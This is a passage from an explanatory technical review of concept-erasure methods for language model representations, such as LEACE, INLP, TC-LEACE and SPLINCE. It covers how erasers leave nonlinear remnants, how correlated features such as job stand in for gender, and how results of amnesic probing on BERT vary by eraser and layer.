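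They also tested the effect of reversing an edit. MiMiC shifts and stretches one group's representations until their average and covariance match the other group's. After the researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-7B's representations of toxic and harmless prompts, a fresh probe recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. A prompt's topic alone gives 71.4%, so the edit appeared to have removed everything else. But when they applied the inverse of the edit, a probe reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited representations, which showed that MiMiC had made toxicity harder to read without removing most of the information.

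### Removing a single direction

Many erasure tests remove only one direction per concept. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tested how well this works for 17 concepts, including deception, sarcasm and negation, in 29 models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence that expressed the concept and one that was meant not to. Henry projected out the difference between the two groups' average representations, then measured the distance between the group averages in the model's final layer, divided by the typical spread within the groups.

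Removing the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, leaving about a third of it, while removing a random direction reduced it by only 0.07%. The 66.3% average omits 21 of the 493 combinations of concept and model because removal did not reduce separation in them. Counting those as zero would lower the average to about 63.5%. Most of the 21 come from GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, where removal often pushed the groups further apart. Henry has no explanation for this.

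The remaining third does not directly measure nonlinear remnants. Projecting out the exact difference between two averages makes them equal at that layer, so a difference in the final layer must have another source. One source is imprecision, because Henry estimated each direction one layer before removing it, and concept directions rotate from layer to layer. Where the two layers could be compared, the cosine between their directions averaged 0.83 (a perfect match would be 1). The other source is later layers, which can rebuild a difference in averages from information that was nonlinear at the edited layer. The experiment does not separate the two.

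Removing the direction had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B. Henry reports how well a probe ranked held-out sentences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.948 before removal and 0.95 after it, whereas in GPT-2 it fell from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry attributes the contrast between the models to Gemma-2 spreading each concept over many more directions than other models do, which makes 250 pairs too few to estimate the difference between the averages. Estimates from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.62 to 0.90 in Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.96 in GPT-2.

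This failure is easier to detect than a nonlinear remnant, because a linear probe can still recover the concept from new examples. More data should also help with it, but does not help with information that no linear eraser targets. Avitan and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same model with 7,200 examples, and their nonlinear probe still recovered gender with 72.2% accuracy.

### Why nonlinear erasers leave remnants too

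A nonlinear eraser removes the features it was built to find, but a classifier can still use other features to predict the concept. *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, introduced kernel erasers and used them to remove gender from word vectors. After erasure, classifiers with the same kernel as the eraser predicted gender with an average accuracy of 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels.

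Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel brought accuracy back to 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used, and erasers that combined several kernels gave no better protection.

Suppose one group's values along a direction are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the other group's are −√2 and √2. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 2, so an eraser that compares only these averages would remove nothing. The average fourth power is 8 in the first group and 4 in the second, so fourth powers still distinguish the groups. Each kernel defines its own set of features, and equalising the groups' averages on one set need not equalise them on another.

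The kernel erasers did little damage to the word vectors. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. Scores on a standard test of bias, which measures whether male names are closer than female names to words such as scientific fields, improved by about half. The improvement was equal for every kernel, including the linear one, so this test would not have revealed how much gender information remained.

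Later methods can erase more of a concept by discarding more of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, the concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection preserved fewer dimensions. A tester who preserves fewer dimensions to satisfy premise 1 risks violating premise 2.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Information can also look nonlinear because the tester has chosen the wrong labels. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, not the board positions. The model's predicted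 next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's representations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate was at least 20% in every layer for linear probes, but as low as 1.7% for two-layer neural networks. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

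| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for linear probes with the new labels, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. These labels suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

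The linear probe scored 75.0% for black and white, but it had learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score about 76.5%.

On odd turns, black discs are "mine", and on even turns they are "yours". Colour therefore combines ownership and turn, just as *c* combined *a* and *b* in the earlier example. Over a whole game, black discs are "mine" about as often as white ones are, so the two colours have similar averages along the ownership direction. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining ownership with the turn.

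Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the ownership direction. They shifted its representations along this direction to change which player owned one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

Neither study erased colour, but the probe results suggest what would happen. If LEACE were fitted to black and white discs from all turns, the average representations of the two colours would be almost the same, so LEACE would change the representations very little. The ownership direction would remain, and the model would still produce legal moves. A tester would conclude that the colours of the discs have no effect on the model's moves, even though working out which moves are legal requires knowing whose discs are where. If the tester had used only odd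 turns, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and LEACE would have erased the ownership direction.

The employer's test of the CV screener could fail in the same way. Suppose the model has a direction that represents whether a candidate's gender is the usual one for the job. If the data set has equal numbers of applications for nursing and engineering, and equal numbers of men and women for each job, men and women will have the same average along that direction. An eraser for gender would leave the direction in place, and the screener could still favour women for nursing and men for engineering. Fitting a separate eraser for each job would expose the difference between men and women within that job. It is unknown how much of the gender information that Avitan and colleagues recovered would become linear with better labels, and how much would remain nonlinear under any label a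 tester might think of.

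## Correlated features that stand in for the erased concept

Where most nurses are women, the word "nurse" is a clue to a candidate's gender, but it is also relevant to their qualifications when the vacancy is for a nurse. A tester who wants to erase gender has to decide whether to treat occupation as part of it, and how to interpret a changed answer depends on that decision.

### When a stand-in counts as the concept

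Suppose two screeners ignore names and pronouns. The job screener gives an extra point to nurses, and the team screener gives an extra point to anyone who has played for a women's football team. In the data, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, while 60% of the women and none of the men have played for a women's team. Each feature is therefore 60 percentage points more common among women. Both screeners come with the explanation that gender played no part.

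Swapping the gender in a CV shows which explanation is true. The swap changes the name, the pronouns and the team but not the job, so it changes the team screener's score and leaves the job screener's the same. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses the same idea to define a feature of the representation as concept-causal if it changes when someone changes the concept and adjusts the input to match. By this definition, the women's team counts as part of gender but the job does not.

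Erasure gives the same result for both screeners. Linear guardedness requires men and women to have the same average on every linear feature, so the eraser has to remove both 60-point gaps, which changes both scores. A narrower eraser that removes only names and pronouns changes neither score.

| Intervention | Job screener | Team screener |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender in the CV | no change | change |
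| Erase until all averages are equal | change | change |
| Erase only names and pronouns | no change | no change |

An eraser that removed the team and kept the job would let the tester tell the screeners apart. To build one, the tester has to know which features change with gender in the input, and a data set that only labels each CV "man" or "woman" does not contain that information.

The definition leaves open how much of the input should change. A narrow swap changes only the words that indicate gender. A wide swap changes whatever would be different if the same person had grown up as a man. He might never have gone into nursing, so the job becomes partly concept-causal. Career breaks are a borderline case even under the narrow swap, since "maternity leave" would have to change but an unexplained one-year gap would not. The narrow swap seems better for checking an explanation, because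 the explanation is about what the model did with this CV, not how the candidate came to have it. Using the narrow swap doesn't show that a screener is fair, though. A screener that took a point off nurses applying for an office job would disadvantage women for no good reason, even though the candidate's gender would play no part in the score.

### Why a probe for gender also uses the job

INLP, which erases a concept by repeatedly training a linear probe and projecting out the probe's direction, depends on the probe having found the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can still use jobs even when the signs of gender alone would let it classify every CV correctly.

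Their proof is about max-margin probes, which are linear probes that make the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point, as large as possible. Logistic regression, a common probe, approaches the max-margin solution under mild conditions if it trains for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

Let each CV have two coordinates. The gender coordinate *g* is positive for women and negative for men, and the job coordinate *j* is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. Some CVs indicate gender more strongly than others:

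| CV | (*g*, *j*) | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, engineer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only *g* classifies all four CVs correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives *g* and *j* equal weight also classifies all four correctly, with a larger margin of √2, or about 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore uses the job.

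According to the lemma, this happens whenever the points nearest the clean probe's boundary follow the correlation. Here those points are the female nurse and the male engineer. The job alone would sort these two correctly by gender but get the other two wrong. The lemma also assumes that the gender and job features occupy separate coordinates and that the data is centred on zero.

To prove it, Kumar and colleagues start from the clean probe and shift a little of its weight to the job, keeping the total length of the weight vector the same. If the gender weight falls to a fraction α of its old value, the job weight can be √(1 − α²) times the old length. With α = 0.99, the gender weight falls by 1% and the job weight becomes about 14% of the old length. For the points nearest the boundary, both weights favor the correct side, so a small enough shift always moves these points further from the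 boundary. The job weight may move other points closer, but they started far enough away that the smallest distance still grows.

INLP now projects out the probe's direction, which gives the right-hand column of the table. Before the projection, a frozen screener that uses only *j* gave both nurses a score of 1. After it, the female nurse gets 0 and the male nurse gets 2, while the female engineer gets −2 and the male engineer gets 0. The projection replaces *j* with (*j* − *g*)/2, so a screener that ignored gender now gives a man two points more than a woman with the same job.

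Gender is still partly readable, because the female engineer and the male nurse lie on opposite sides of zero. INLP would therefore run a second round, remove the one direction that remains, and put all four CVs at (0, 0). Kumar and colleagues also prove more generally that each projection along a new direction shrinks the representations, and that after enough projections nothing may be left.

### Classifiers that never used the concept

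Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments, because real probes train for a finite time and real representations do not keep concepts in separate coordinates. To get classifiers that were known to ignore a concept, they trained only on examples with one value of that concept, so that it could not help with the task.

They did this for three real tasks, using the language model RoBERTa:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never" as the concept
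- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the concept

They then kept the classifiers frozen and fitted INLP on data sets in which the task and concept labels agreed in anywhere from 50% of examples (no correlation) to nearly all of them. An eraser that removed only the concept would not have changed the classifiers' accuracy.

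At every level of correlation except zero, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance on the contradiction task and to below 60% on the two Twitter tasks.

In a fourth, synthetic task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. Length is easy to edit, so Kumar and colleagues could directly measure how far the classifier relied on it. A usual precaution with INLP is to stop as soon as accuracy on the main task falls. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy fell after about seven projections. The classifier had not used length before the erasure, but by then the erasure had made it do so, and changing a sentence's length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

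They traced this to the probes. For each probe, they took the examples that go against the correlation and compared its accuracy on them with that of a clean probe, one that had no correlation to rely on. Their spuriousness score is the relative shortfall, so a probe with 60% accuracy would score 0.25 if the clean probe had 80%. In the early rounds of INLP, the probes for length scored close to 1, the worst possible value, so they were relying heavily on the number words.

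Kumar and colleagues say their results undermine amnesic probing, the erasure test that Elazar and colleagues ran with INLP, because erasing a concept lowered performance even in classifiers that did not use it. This damage casts much more doubt on findings that a concept mattered than on findings that it did not. The worst figures also come from running INLP for more rounds than a careful tester would.

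Probe accuracy cannot show whether the concept's own features are gone. If the task and concept labels match in 80% of examples, a probe can reach 80% accuracy from the task features alone. Kumar and colleagues saw this with another removal method, which trains the classifier against a probe that tries to recover the concept. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of the correlation, but the classifiers still relied on the concept.

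They expect any removal method built on probes to fail in similar ways. One response is to remove the concept without probes, as Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) do in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Their erasers use group averages and covariances to compute what to remove, so they have no margin to maximise. But a group average also reflects whatever is correlated with the concept, so the job still influences what gets removed.

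### Erasing gender overall or within each job

The job coordinate is now 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and the gender coordinate is 1 for women and 0 for men. Men and women are equal in number, and again 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. LEACE sets the gender coordinate to 0.5 for everyone. Women average 0.8 on the job coordinate and men average 0.2. LEACE must also remove this gap, so it lowers every woman's value by 0.3 and raises every man's by 0.3.

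Both groups now average 0.5. But female nurses have a job value of 0.7 and male nurses have 1.3, while women in other jobs have −0.3 and men in other jobs have 0.3. If a frozen screener accepts anyone with a job value above 0.8, it accepts every nurse before the erasure but only the male nurses afterward. The tester sees the answers change and wrongly concludes that the screener used gender, when it used only the job.

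The four values are also all different, so a nonlinear reader can recover everyone's gender from the job coordinate, which used to be the same for all nurses. Something similar can happen with real data. He et al. tried a method that predicts each representation from the protected attribute and subtracts the prediction. On chest X-rays, a neural network could then recover the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis more easily than it could without erasure.

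He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid the conflict. They distinguish global linear guardedness, under which men and women have the same average overall, from task-conditional linear guardedness, under which they have the same average within each task label, here each job. Take any linear score that satisfies the task-conditional version. Let *m*₁ be its average for nurses and *m*₀ its average for everyone else, and let π_w and π_m be the shares of women and men who are nurses. Then:

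women's average = π_w *m*₁ + (1 − π_w) *m*₀

men's average = π_m *m*₁ + (1 − π_m) *m*₀

difference = (π_w − π_m)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) = β(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here β = π_w − π_m, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example. Global guardedness requires the difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, *m*₁ must equal *m*₀, and the score no longer distinguishes nurses from anyone else on average. An eraser that achieves global guardedness can therefore keep a linear job signal only by treating men and women with the same job differently, as LEACE did above.

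Stronger erasure does not help; He and colleagues prove the same result for full statistical independence and for scores of any kind. If gender and job are associated and the erased representation is independent of gender, then any score computed from it that still carries information about the job must also depend on gender among people with the same job.

The size of the side effect is also predictable. Before erasure, nurses are 1 above everyone else on the job coordinate. After LEACE, a female nurse is 0.4 above a man in another job, and a male nurse is 1.6 above a woman in another job. In general, LEACE multiplies the first gap by 1 − β and the second by 1 + β. The people who fit the stereotype, 80% of this data, become harder to tell apart by job.

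### Imputation and conditional leakage

He and colleagues separate two ways of learning a sensitive attribute from a representation. Imputation means inferring it from the task label, as when someone guesses that a nurse is a woman. Conditional leakage is the information about the attribute that the representation adds among people with the same task label.

They measure both by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random woman above a random man, with ties counting as half. Suppose the score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The woman is a nurse and the man is not in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. They tie in 32% of pairs, since both are nurses in 16% and neither is in another 16%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which agrees with the general formula ½ + β/2.

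If a representation contains no information about gender beyond what the job provides, no reader can score above 0.8, so a higher score means there is conditional leakage. A score of 0.8 or less does not rule out such leakage, because erasure may have obscured the difference between nurses and non-nurses while leaving men and women distinguishable within each job.

This happened with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. Earlier research had found that models use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis, so a doctor could have reason to test an explanation that doesn't mention it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77 and predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone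 gives an AUROC of 0.886.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to the representations of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They then trained new probes, some linear and some small neural networks, on the erased representations and tested them on other patients.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
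| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the best reader scored 0.804, which is below 0.886, so a tester who made only that comparison would find no sign of leakage beyond the diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, however, readers still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Linear readers reached only 0.606, so much of the remaining signal was nonlinear.

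LEACE also made the diagnosis much harder to predict with a linear classifier, but hardly affected a neural network trained on the erased representations. The information about the lung was still there in another form. The later layers of a frozen model might not be able to use that form, and this alone could change the model's answers.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on face photographs from the CelebA data set, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. In most pairs, the attributes were only weakly associated. After LEACE, the AUROC for the attribute within each task label averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing. For CLIP, a linear reader given the task label had an average AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third with the strongest association. The increase fits the theorem that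 stronger association forces more linear leakage within task labels if the task signal stays. The nonlinear leakage was much larger and would be a problem even without any association.

### Keeping the job and erasing the rest

TC-LEACE (Task-Conditional LEACE) removes only the differences between the groups' averages within each task label and otherwise changes the representations as little as possible, so it gives up global guardedness. With two task labels and two groups, it removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires the task and group labels for every example, but it then applies the same formula to every new representation without needing the task label.

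In the example with two coordinates, male and female nurses differ only in the gender coordinate, as do men and women in other jobs. TC-LEACE keeps the job coordinate and replaces the gender coordinate with the share of women in the person's job, which is 0.8 for nurses and 0.2 for everyone else. A screener's answers therefore change if it uses the gender coordinate but not if it uses only the job. A feature for a women's football team would also lose its correlation with gender within each job, so a test with TC-LEACE can distinguish a screener that uses the job from one that uses the team, which a test with LEACE could not.

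On the X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear reader's loss on the diagnosis from 0.176 to 0.042, and within each diagnosis the tube was about as detectable as after LEACE. On the photographs, it helped mainly with strongly associated pairs. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

TC-LEACE can distinguish the screeners only because the tester has specified the job as a permitted feature. If the tester doesn't also list career breaks, TC-LEACE removes their connection with gender too, although a narrow swap would leave an unexplained break unchanged. The method also needs enough examples of every combination, which can be hard to find. For example, the X-ray collection has only 170 images with a tube and no pneumothorax.

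It can also make a real effect look small. Suppose a screener's score is the gender coordinate, so women score 1 and men score 0. After TC-LEACE, women average 0.68 and men 0.32, because the coordinate still reflects how many women work in each job. The permitted feature, job, is therefore acting as a hidden proxy for gender. A tester who compares these averages would find that 36% of the gap had survived, although the screener used only gender.

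### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE tries to keep global guardedness and protect the task as well. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce it with the case of a CV screener, where erasing gender may damage information about professions. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If *P* is the matrix that the eraser applies to centred representations, Σ_rc the covariance between the representation and the concept, and Σ_ry the covariance between the representation and a task label *y*, SPLINCE requires:

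P Σ_rc = 0 and P Σ_ry = Σ_ry

The equation on the left is linear guardedness, which LEACE also satisfies. The one on the right requires the erased representation to have the same covariance with the task label as the original. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE picks the one that moves the representations least. A solution exists as long as the concept and the task do not covary with the representation along the same direction.

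The three erasers change the job coordinate as follows.

| CV | Share of CVs | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Man, nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Woman, other job | 10% | 0 | −0.3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Man, other job | 40% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 |

LEACE reduces the difference between the average nurse and the average non-nurse from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE restores it to 1, as designed, but does so by stretching the values that LEACE produces, which widens the gap between male and female nurses from 0.6 to 0.94. He et al. show that some such gap is unavoidable, because SPLINCE achieves global guardedness and keeps the linear task signal. For a frozen screener that uses only the job coordinate, the average size of the change in score is 0.3 with either eraser, so an erasure test would wrongly implicate gender to the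 same extent with both.

Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE makes no difference if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased representations without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) and the loss has a single minimum. Both erasers remove the same directions, so an invertible linear map turns one result into the other, and the new classifier can adjust its weights to compensate for that map. In the table, SPLINCE's distances from 0.5 are LEACE's divided by 0.64, so a classifier retrained on SPLINCE's output would need a weight 0.64 times as large. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between the two erasers for retrained linear readers.

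The choice does matter for a frozen model, because its weights cannot adjust. Holstege and colleagues argue that SPLINCE may be more precise for interventions meant to explain a frozen model, because it has fewer side effects on related concepts. For example, it might remove gender bias and keep grammatical gender. They report that it reduced performance on the main task less than earlier erasers did on two benchmarks, Bias in Bios (short biographies labelled by profession) and WinoBias (a test for gender stereotypes about occupations). These results are evidence that SPLINCE preserves useful information, but they do not test whether using it leads to correct conclusions about what a model relied on.

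The result of an erasure test with SPLINCE depends heavily on which label SPLINCE preserves. Suppose the screener's output is a linear score partly determined by gender, and the tester has SPLINCE preserve the screener's own decision. The covariance between the score and the original decision would then stay exactly the same, so a tester who measured the effect of erasure by that covariance would find no change, however much gender had contributed.

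## The same test with different erasers and at different layers

BERT learned to fill in missing words in text. The blank in "She put the ___ on the table" needs a noun, so BERT could plausibly use part of speech to fill it. Three research groups have tested this by erasing part of speech from BERT's representations. Both the size of the effect they measured and the layer where it is largest depend heavily on the eraser.

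### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues ran the first of these tests and named the method amnesic probing. They labelled words with 12 coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A linear probe predicted the labels with 92.3% accuracy from BERT's last-layer representations, which have 768 numbers per token. Always guessing the most common label would score 31.8%.

INLP erased part of speech by removing 12 directions per round, one for each label. It needed 22 rounds, or 264 directions, before a new linear classifier did barely better than guessing.

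BERT's accuracy at predicting words then fell from 94.12% to 61.92%. The original accuracy was high because the words were visible in the input and BERT mostly just had to reproduce them. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word BERT had to predict, the drop was from 56.98% to 33.28%.

Removing 264 directions might lower accuracy whatever information they contained. As a control, the researchers removed 264 random directions, and accuracy on visible words fell only to 89.65%. They took the difference of about 28 points between the two removals as evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

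Their other control checked whether INLP had also removed unrelated information. They attached the correct label to each erased representation, as 32 extra numbers, and trained the prediction layer to use it. Accuracy rose to 97.26%. BERT scores about the same when it gets the labels without erasure, so the labels seemed to make up for everything INLP had removed.

The errors are also consistent with BERT losing information about part of speech. When the words were hidden, the erasure lowered accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Knowing the part of speech helps more in predicting a determiner, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

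### Different erasers point to different layers

In the *LEACE* paper, Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 parts of speech, erasing them at one layer of BERT at a time. They doubted that INLP's effect could be attributed to part of speech, because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, far more than LEACE, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing after 20 rounds of INLP.

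Erasure with INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6. Erasure with LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. A tester who erased part of speech at layer 6 would therefore have reached opposite conclusions with the two erasers.

Elazar and colleagues' earlier results for individual layers suggest that layer 11 is the better answer. They also used INLP, but subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random directions. For visible words, the remaining effect was largest at layer 11, at 41 points. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect general damage, although the two studies used different sets of labels. For hidden words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the layer with the largest effect also depends on whether the words are visible or hidden.

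Even with a single eraser, the effect can change direction between layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase negation from BERT, then tested the model on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Erasure at layer 6 reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasure at the deeper layers slightly improved the results on average.

### Erasing at every layer

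A tester who doesn't know which layer matters could erase the concept at every layer. This would also stop later layers from using a linear form of the concept that they had restored. INLP is too destructive for this, because the damage from each layer adds up until the model produces gibberish. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE instead and called the procedure concept scrubbing.

They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the erased representations to the second, fitted a new eraser there, and repeated this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work, because each erasure changes the representations that later layers produce.

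They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families and measured how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
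| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure made almost no difference, so Belrose and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. According to them, SAL caused larger losses because it also damaged other information, so a tester who used only SAL would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

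LEACE may also have led to an overestimate. The last row shows the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model missing only part-of-speech information should do at least as well, since it could still use those frequencies and much of the context. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than this predictor. Part of their loss must come from later layers processing the altered representations poorly, or from damage to other information.

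### Three erasers at the same layer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection at BERT's last layer, using the same 12 parts of speech as the original study. Mean projection computes the difference between each class's average representation and the average of all other classes, then projects out these differences in one step. The table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words, which was 94.12% before erasure.

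| Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 27.73 |
| INLP, 2025 study | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 17.26 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 7.18 |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 3.77 |

All four tests suggest that BERT uses information related to part of speech, but the largest effect is about seven times the smallest. When the words were hidden, the differences in the 2025 study were 21.0 points for INLP, 8.3 for mean projection and 6.3 for LEACE.

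A linear probe can't show which figure is right. After each of the three erasures in the 2025 study, a probe for part of speech scored between 24% and 34%, so all three had removed nearly everything such a probe could use. LEACE's smaller effect could mean that it did less damage to other information, or that it left more information about part of speech in a form that BERT can still use.

The control with random directions was unreliable for INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also erased 45 finer parts of speech, which separate, for example, singular from plural nouns. INLP reduced accuracy to 14.60%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it further, to 4.86%. The same happened with dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence. Accuracy was 8.74% after INLP and 4.67% after random removal. Under this control, neither result is evidence that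 BERT uses the erased property.

For the finer parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had found the opposite, with 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after random removal. INLP depends on random starting weights, and it removed 585 directions in their run but 765 in the later one. A representation in BERT has 768 dimensions. INLP's 765 directions were not all linearly independent, so removing them eliminated only 617 dimensions. Random directions are almost always linearly independent, so removing 765 of them leaves just three dimensions. The control therefore destroyed more of the representation than the erasure it was supposed to match.

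Mean projection and LEACE, which removed only 45 directions, gave a clearer result for the finer parts of speech. Accuracy fell to 65.39% with mean projection and 70.96% with LEACE, but stayed near 94% when random directions were removed. Both erasers also reduced accuracy more than random removal did for dependency labels.

But this control is too easy to pass when an eraser removes few directions. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain, on average, about 1.6% of a representation's squared length. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used mean projection to remove 12 chosen directions, the cosine similarity between the old and new representations averaged 0.91, so the projection removed roughly 17% of the squared length. An equally large change in directions unrelated to part of speech might also have reduced accuracy. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number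 of directions.

For the finer parts of speech, giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to 92.2% after INLP and 96.8% after the other two erasures. For dependency labels, it restored accuracy to 87.1% after INLP and nearly 97% after the others. INLP had evidently removed information that the labels could not replace.

For the 12 coarse parts of speech, though, accuracy recovered to 96.5–97% with every eraser, so the control gave no reason to prefer LEACE's estimate of 4 points to INLP's estimate of 17. The control involves training the prediction layer, which may learn to predict without other information that the eraser removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that an eraser could pass this control even if it had removed unrelated properties.

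### How later layers restore a concept

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, amnesic probing assumes that erasers can surgically remove information about a property. Even if an eraser did this perfectly at one layer, later layers might restore it. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the representation it receives, so a later layer can add back a component that the eraser set to zero.

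Elazar and colleagues looked for this by erasing coarse part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the later layers. When the words were visible, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered these probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, while erasure at the remaining layers lowered them by 17 to 46 points.

For hidden words, by contrast, probes on all later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1% after erasure at layer 2, not far above the 31.8% for guessing.

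A likely reason is that a visible word remains identifiable after the eraser removes its part of speech. If a representation still encodes that the word is "the", a later layer can recover that it is a determiner. For a hidden word, BERT has only the context. Part-of-speech information may also come from the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, because Elazar and colleagues did not apply the eraser to them. Their experiment does not show how much each source contributed.

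Ordinary tokens can also hold copies of information about their neighbours. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how this information moves. They damaged part of a model's input, restored the undamaged representations at selected tokens, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed.

In a 10-layer model trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged token at the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged tokens had the larger effect, because the consequences of the damage had spread to them. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from restoring the token from which the model makes its prediction. Garg and Beck found the same shift in larger language models, including Qwen3-32B.

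They did not erase concepts, but the same movement of information would affect an erasure test. If a tester erased gender only from a candidate's first name, the CV screener could still use copies of that information that earlier layers had made at other tokens. The tester would need to erase gender at every token, and information spreads between tokens at different depths in different tasks.

### Compensation by other components

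Other parts of a model can also make up for a loss without restoring the erased representation. The two main kinds of layer in a language model are attention layers, which move information between tokens and consist of several heads that work in parallel, and MLP layers, which process each token separately.

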